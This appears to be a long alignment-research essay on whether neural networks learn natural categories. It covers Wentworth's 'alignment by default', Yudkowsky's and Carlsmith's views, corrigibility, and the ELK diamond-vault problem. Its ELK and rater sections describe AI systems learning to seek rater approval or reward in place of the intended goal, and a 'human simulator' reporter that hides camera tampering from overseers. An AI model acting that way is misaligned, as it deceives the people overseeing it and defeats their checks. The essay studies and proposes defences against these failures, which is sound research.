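The choice between the coin and the wall doesn't change what the agent does now, but it may matter for explaining the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls her opponent Bob's bet. Only four tens would beat her, and Bob is playing very confidently. Alice may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. She would call in either case. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code might show whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only if the variables mean what their names suggest.

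Researchers could look for a similar difference inside the agent. If it has a state that represents where the coin is, and changing this state sends the agent somewhere else, the coin interpretation describes part of how the agent works. If no such state affects its movements, the supposed belief about the coin adds nothing to the explanation that "it runs right". Such evidence helps decide between the interpretations by showing what causes the agent's movements, and neither interpreter needs to mention eligibility.

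The two descriptions also suggest different results from further training. Someone who thinks the agent wants the coin will expect a few levels with the coin elsewhere to correct its mistake, so that it then collects coins everywhere. Someone who thinks it wants the wall will expect a slower change, because the agent has to acquire a new goal. But these are only rules of thumb. The result depends on the weights, the new data and the optimiser, and two interpreters who could compute it would agree on it. An experimenter could run the training and count how many levels the change takes. The better rule of thumb would be the one that matched how easily this network learns, regardless of which goal was more natural.

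Finally, people ascribe goals for purposes other than prediction. According to *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, we ascribe preferences to human beings partly so that we can satisfy those preferences. A helper who thought the agent wanted the coin would bring it the coin, while one who thought it wanted the wall would clear its path. If the agent were a person, the wrong choice could do harm, even if both helpers had predicted every movement correctly.

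Engineers usually have a different purpose, which is to hold a system to what they promised its users. For the delivery robot, the standard is the blue door as its users understand "blue" and "door", and English is a sensible choice of L because the promise was in English. A trip to the red door fails that standard however we interpret the robot's goal, but the remedy depends on the interpretation. A robot that is mistaken about which door is blue may need only a better camera, while a robot that wants the leftmost door would use the better camera to find that door.

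## Can an alignment strategy rely on networks learning the world's natural categories?

Some alignment researchers hope to avoid such repairs. They expect capable networks to form roughly the concepts people have, including concepts of what people want. Engineers would then only have to get a system to aim at one of those concepts. This would work even if naturalness doesn't influence gradient descent directly, as long as the world's regularities make the right concept easy to learn and the training signal favours it over the alternatives.

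### Alignment by default

John Wentworth set out the simplest version of this strategy in *Alignment By Default* (August 2020). He asked whether AI might end up aligned even if researchers just kept adding data and computing power and using whatever seemed to work.

Wentworth starts with an imaginary simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation contains all the information about their values, but picking those values out would require a complicated rule. The same is true of the trees in a simulated forest, yet image networks often represent trees with a single neuron or direction. Wentworth explains this by saying that "tree" is a natural abstraction. He thinks "human" is one too, and that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with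 a simple representation of human values.

Developers would then train the system on data about what people want, which are only ever a proxy for human values. Wentworth hopes the data will be so noisy that the system does well by using its existing representation of values, and never learns enough about how people collected the data to do better. The data would have to be good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal the collection process, and he warns that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. He gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance, assuming that the system already represented human values simply. Multiplying by 70 per cent gives 7 to 14 per cent, which is consistent with his overall short-term estimate of about 10 per cent. He gave perhaps half that in the long term, when AIs would have to align their own successors.

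In a later comment, Wentworth gave a probability of at least 85 per cent to a related claim, that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He was less certain that human values themselves are natural abstractions. The difference matters because a network could have good concepts of pain and friendship without any concept of how a person weighs one against the other.

*Alignment By Default* relies on training to give the system its goal. In 2022, Wentworth proposed setting the goal directly in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Researchers would find the system's internal concept for the goal they want it to pursue, find the process it uses to search for plans, and connect the two. For the two delivery robots that differ only in their last layer, this would mean replacing the layer that favours the leftmost door with the one that favours blue. Wentworth guessed that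 "user intention" would be easier to express in a system's own concepts than "human values". He also thought the method was too fragile for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

The method assumes that the system has a general search process that can work towards different goals. Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, doubted this in the comments. He argued that a model that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It may compare ten, and most of the work is coming up with those ten, using habits that suit the old goal. Wentworth replied that some shortcuts suit many goals. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the target is a useful guide wherever the target is. Another commenter's example, the chess program Stockfish, supports Shah. Stockfish relies on specialised knowledge of which positions win, and most of it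 would be useless to a player who wanted to own as many pawns as possible.

Corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, is another proposed target. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell argue that it may be a natural structure. Someone working in a restaurant can stay out of most people's way without knowing their ultimate goals, because the same considerate strategy works for many goals. Wentworth and Lorell ask whether a mind could have only goals of this accommodating kind. Max Harms, in *CAST: Corrigibility as Singular Target*, regards corrigibility as a fairly simple concept and proposes that developers train for it alone.

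Wentworth's current plan relies much less on luck. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he wants to understand abstraction well enough to read a network's concepts reliably, then choose a target among them and aim the search at it. This requires a theory that nobody has yet. He regards natural latents as the main progress so far, but calls the question of how networks represent the structure of their environment "wide open".

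### Yudkowsky's objection and Carlsmith's middle position

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, described the thoughts of AI systems as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth's 2024 essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to this claim. If human concepts have no short translation into a system's concepts, nobody can specify human values, or even "do what I mean", accurately enough, and a very powerful system would sooner or later act on the errors in the translation. Wentworth thinks a 99 per cent probability of doom would be reasonable in such a world, but he puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about concepts at only about 10 to 20 per cent.

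Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than his 2022 claim. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects AI and human concepts to differ more when they are about possible actions, and most when they are "reflective", meaning that their boundaries depend on how the thinker works. One of his examples is "easy to understand". How easy something is depends on who is trying to understand it, and an AI that has nothing like effort might instead sort problems by which methods solve them. He counts both human values and corrigibility as heavily reflective.

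Someone who believes the world has natural categories could accept all of this, because electrons are among the best examples of a natural kind and "easy to understand" is among the worst. If Yudkowsky is right, networks may well learn the world's natural categories, but these don't include the goals that matter most. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* similarly objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the architecture of the mind that has them.

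Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter on Wentworth's 2024 essay, answered that a system that has to predict people needs to represent what they are trying to do. He compares this to predicting students' mistakes in mathematics, which is easier for a teacher who knows the right answers. Similarly, knowing what people are trying to express when they talk about their values makes it easier to predict what they will say. The argument is plausible for systems trained on human writing, and it doesn't require human values to be natural in Lewis's sense. But the network's representation of those values might never become a goal.

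Yudkowsky guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI in any intended direction. Wentworth, the most prominent defender of natural abstractions, replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do that either. So he does not think that training a network with the right concepts is enough to aim it reliably.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between the two in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He points out that current models learn what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean early on, from human text, and concepts available this early are more likely to shape a system's motives. Our ancestors, by contrast, had no concept of reproductive fitness, so natural selection couldn't give them that goal directly. Carlsmith adds that finding readable concepts in networks is less surprising if those concepts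 correspond to joints in nature, though he warns that researchers may be selecting the readable ones.

Carlsmith still thinks it quite plausible that AI systems will have strange motives, but how much this matters depends on what the systems are for. An AI that will optimise the whole future needs almost exactly the right values, whereas one that follows instructions needs to reject dangerous options only in the situations it actually meets. A somewhat odd concept of "dangerous" might be good enough for that. He compares this to image classifiers, which misread specially altered pictures but can still be reliable enough to use. On this view, an adequate goal need not match a natural category exactly. He concedes that strange motives would make it harder to predict what a system will do in a new situation, and that relying on such systems would be extremely dangerous if they were smarter than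 people.

### What has to be true

A strategy that relies on natural categories needs six things to be true. Researchers have some evidence for each, but usually in cases much simpler than human values.

| Condition | What researchers have shown | What is still a hope |
|---|---|---|
| The intended goal lies at a natural joint. | A few physical quantities, such as the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, summarise what distant parts of a system share. | Human values or corrigibility are natural in a similar way. |
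| The network represents it. | Different networks share many broad categories, and language models represent some traits of character. | They represent what is good as well as what people call good. |
| It is cheap by the network's own measure. | In small networks, how easily each clue is learned alone predicts which one wins. | The intended goal is cheap in a large model, where nobody has measured this. |
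| No rival joint fits the training signal better. | A few well-chosen examples can decide between two known rivals. | Developers have thought of every rival that matters. |
| The goal attaches to the right representation. | Fine-tuning can build broad behaviour on a category the model already has. | It will build on the intended category. |
| The goal survives further training. | Some effects of earlier text and earlier goals last through later training. | They also last through long training on scores that reward something slightly different. |

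If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, all six would hold only about 26 per cent of the time. They probably aren't independent. A property with many traces in the data is more likely both to be represented and to take few resources to compute, so a goal that meets the first condition has a better chance of meeting the next two. But being natural doesn't help a goal against its rivals in the same way, because they can be natural too.

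### What the raters approve

Developers can't reward a model for being good, so they reward it when a human rater approves of an answer or a program records a high score. "What is good", "what raters approve" and "what gets recorded as reward" agree in most training examples. In the examples where they disagree, the last two fit better.

Unlike grue or the robot's mixed goal, these rivals may be at least as natural, by Lewis's standards, as the goal the developers intended. Approval is a psychological state with regular causes and effects, and a recorded score is a physical state of a computer, whereas philosophers disagree about whether goodness causes anything. The rivals also affect training more, since every update depends on a label or a score, while goodness affects an update only if the rater or the program detects it. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* names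 some form of reward-seeking as the most notable candidate for an unintended motive, and reports that developers have already seen various signs of such motives.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyses this kind of rival using an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor predicts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture. To predict that picture, the predictor must in some sense represent that someone has tampered with the camera. The researchers therefore want to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer.

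A reporter could learn to do this in two ways. A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person watching the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | yes | yes | yes |
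| A thief takes the diamond in full view | no | no | no |
| A thief takes the diamond and fools the camera | no | yes | yes |

If the training data include only the first two kinds of case, both reporters answer perfectly. If they also include a case of the third kind by accident, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it makes the same mistake as the person.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately ignore gerrymandered reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". They expect ordinary regularisation (training methods that discourage needless complexity) to exclude these. A strong bias towards natural properties would also exclude the banana reporter, but it would not clearly exclude the human simulator, because what a person would believe is an ordinary subject for psychology. This is a serious problem for the strategy, because the human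 simulator is the most dangerous of the reporters that the bias was supposed to exclude.

### The price of the raters' mistakes

The two-part code, which adds the length of a rule to the length of the corrections it needs, shows how much simpler the intended goal would have to be than a rule that reproduces the raters' errors. Suppose raters label 10,000 answers and make systematic errors on 1 per cent of them, for instance by approving confident answers in fields they don't know. A rule that describes exactly what the raters approve needs no corrections. The intended goal disagrees with 100 of the labels, so its total length includes the corrections for them.

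The cost per label is the binary entropy of the error rate p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.01 this is about 0.0808 bits per label, so 10,000 labels take about 808 bits. An ideal compressor will therefore select the intended goal over "what raters approve" only if the intended goal is at least 808 bits simpler for that network.

The rule that human raters follow may take fewer than 808 extra bits to describe if the network already represents what is good. The network can combine that concept with a description of the raters' bias, such as "or sounds confident about an unfamiliar field". Suppose this addition takes 200 bits and accounts for all the errors. The intended goal needs 808 bits to encode the same errors, so the raters' rule gives a total description that is 608 bits shorter. The intended goal gives the shorter total only if the errors have no short description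 in terms of concepts the network already has, and systematic errors usually have one.

The same arithmetic gives Wentworth's window a definite size. Suppose that "what raters approve" takes 1,000 bits, the intended goal takes 500, and a crude rule, "sounds polite", takes 200 but gets 20 per cent of the labels wrong. The totals in bits are:

| Labels | "Sounds polite" | Intended goal | "What raters approve" |
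|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 272 | 508 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 922 | 581 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 7,419 | 1,308 | 1,000 |

The intended goal has the shortest total when there are between about 470 and 6,200 labels. Politeness has the shortest total with fewer labels, and the raters' rule does with more. If the raters' rule took only 530 bits, the intended goal would not have the shortest total for any number of labels.

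Random errors have a different effect from systematic ones, because no rule predicts them. Suppose a faulty button also reverses a tenth of the labels at random. The systematic errors are then harder to tell from the random ones, and at 10,000 labels the intended goal's disadvantage falls from 808 bits to about 250. The window now runs from about 900 labels to about 20,000. So Wentworth's wish for noisy data makes sense only if most of the noise is random, and raters who share a blind spot produce systematic errors instead.

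Nobody knows the real description lengths for a large model, and gradient descent only roughly resembles an ideal compressor. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact lengths. As long as the systematic errors remain, collecting more labels from the same raters makes the network more likely to learn their approval instead of the intended goal.

### Data that separate the rivals

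The most direct alternative is to correct the labels. If experts recheck all 10,000 answers and fix the 100 errors, the intended goal will fit every label, and "what ordinary raters approve" will now need the 808 bits to specify its 100 exceptions.

But "what careful experts approve" fits perfectly as well. Christiano and colleagues consider successively better evaluators, including people with AI assistants, and each time they find a possible reporter that simulates the improved evaluators. If a thief understands something that even those evaluators don't, the reporter fails in the same way as before. To rule out every such simulator, developers need cases where they can learn the truth by some other means, such as sending someone to open the vault. They can check whether a diamond is there this way, but it is much harder to find out whether an answer was good.

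This approach depends little on the world having natural categories. Developers have to think of the rivals first, then know the right answer in cases where the rivals differ. Some rivals will remain whatever data developers collect, and developers then rely on the network's inductive bias to avoid the gerrymandered ones. That bias can come from the architecture and optimiser, whether or not it matches any division in the world.

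### Changing what is cheap

Developers can also try to make the intended goal easier to learn than its rivals. Christiano and colleagues first consider penalizing complexity. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary that links the predictor's concepts to human ones. The translator should therefore be simpler if the two sets of concepts are similar. But if the predictor represents a room as atoms, answering how many people are in it requires a dictionary that links atoms to molecules, molecules to bodies and bodies to people. As the predictor becomes more detailed, the dictionary may keep growing while the model of human reasoning stays the same size.

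Natural categories would help alignment a great deal. If strong predictors converge on concepts close to ours, translating between the two is simple, so an ordinary preference for simplicity favours a network that reports honestly what it knows. Otherwise, the same preference favours a network that simulates what a human would say.

Penalties for other features have similar weaknesses. A translator might be faster than a simulator because it can reuse the predictor's work, but a large enough dictionary would cancel this advantage. Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalising reporters that rely on the last stages of the predictor's computation, where the finished video appears. In their counterexample, a skilled thief first rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond in place, then steals it only if nobody will be able to tell. What people will believe is then settled before what will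 happen to the diamond, so a reporter penalised for relying on late stages does better to report the belief. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A simulator could pass this test by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would believe.

These counterexamples show that the proposals could fail, but not how often they would. The Alignment Research Center wants a method that works however the predictor makes its predictions, so it rejects a proposal if it finds one possible failure. A developer who only needs a method that usually works could reasonably try several of these penalties together, as Christiano and colleagues recommend.

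Pretraining can make a category easy to learn even if the category isn't natural. For example, a model that has read many stories about well-behaved AIs may find it easy to learn to behave like them. Other researchers would shape motives through the reward function. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* takes humans' innate social and moral drives as a possible model, but says that finding code that would produce good motives is an unsolved problem. The idea is appealing because a system with drives like ours might share the reflective concepts that Yudkowsky expects other AIs to lack.

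Corrigibility may not have to be natural either. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) gives a method for turning nearly any goal into a corrigible version without loss of performance. The method uses predictions of the reward an agent would get if it could prevent updates to its goal without giving anything up. Developers would then write corrigibility into the goal instead of hoping that a network finds it. But the network would still have to learn the new goal from examples, and those examples could also fit other goals.

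### Checking the representations

Researchers could instead look inside the network to see which concept its behaviour depends on. Of the three approaches, this one relies most on the network having learned natural categories, because people have to recognise the concept when they find it.

If a single neuron tracks the diamond, researchers can read that neuron, although they must make sure it doesn't track what people think about the diamond. Finding a familiar concept is much harder when it corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's activity. Christiano and colleagues warn that a reporter can then, in effect, invent the structure that researchers are looking for, and Putnam's argument about reference had the same form. A short dictionary for translating the network's activity into the concept is strong evidence that the concept is there, but a dictionary longer than the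 network itself provides hardly any.

Checking whether the answers are consistent can help even when nobody can read the concept. Christiano and colleagues imagine an innocent-looking action that is the first step in tampering with the camera. Given this action, the predictor assigns a probability of 49 per cent to tampering and 1 per cent to a successful defence of the diamond. People notice the action but don't know what it means. A direct translator would report the predictor's two figures. A human simulator has to account for how often the diamond looks safe after this action, so it assigns about 25 per cent to tampering and 25 per cent to a safe diamond, but only 0.5 per cent to both together. If the two were independent, both would happen about 6 per cent of the time. This unexplained negative correlation would suggest that the reporter is simulating human reasoning instead of translating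 what the predictor represents. A more elaborate simulator could learn to hide the pattern, but that might take more computation than answering honestly.

Christiano and colleagues would also train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that has learned the wrong rule will most likely give the answer a person would give, so a report of tampering that no person would have made deserves attention even if it comes from only one reporter. This strategy relies much less on networks favoring natural categories than a single training run does, because the direct translator doesn't have to be the rule that networks usually learn, as long as at least one reporter learns it.
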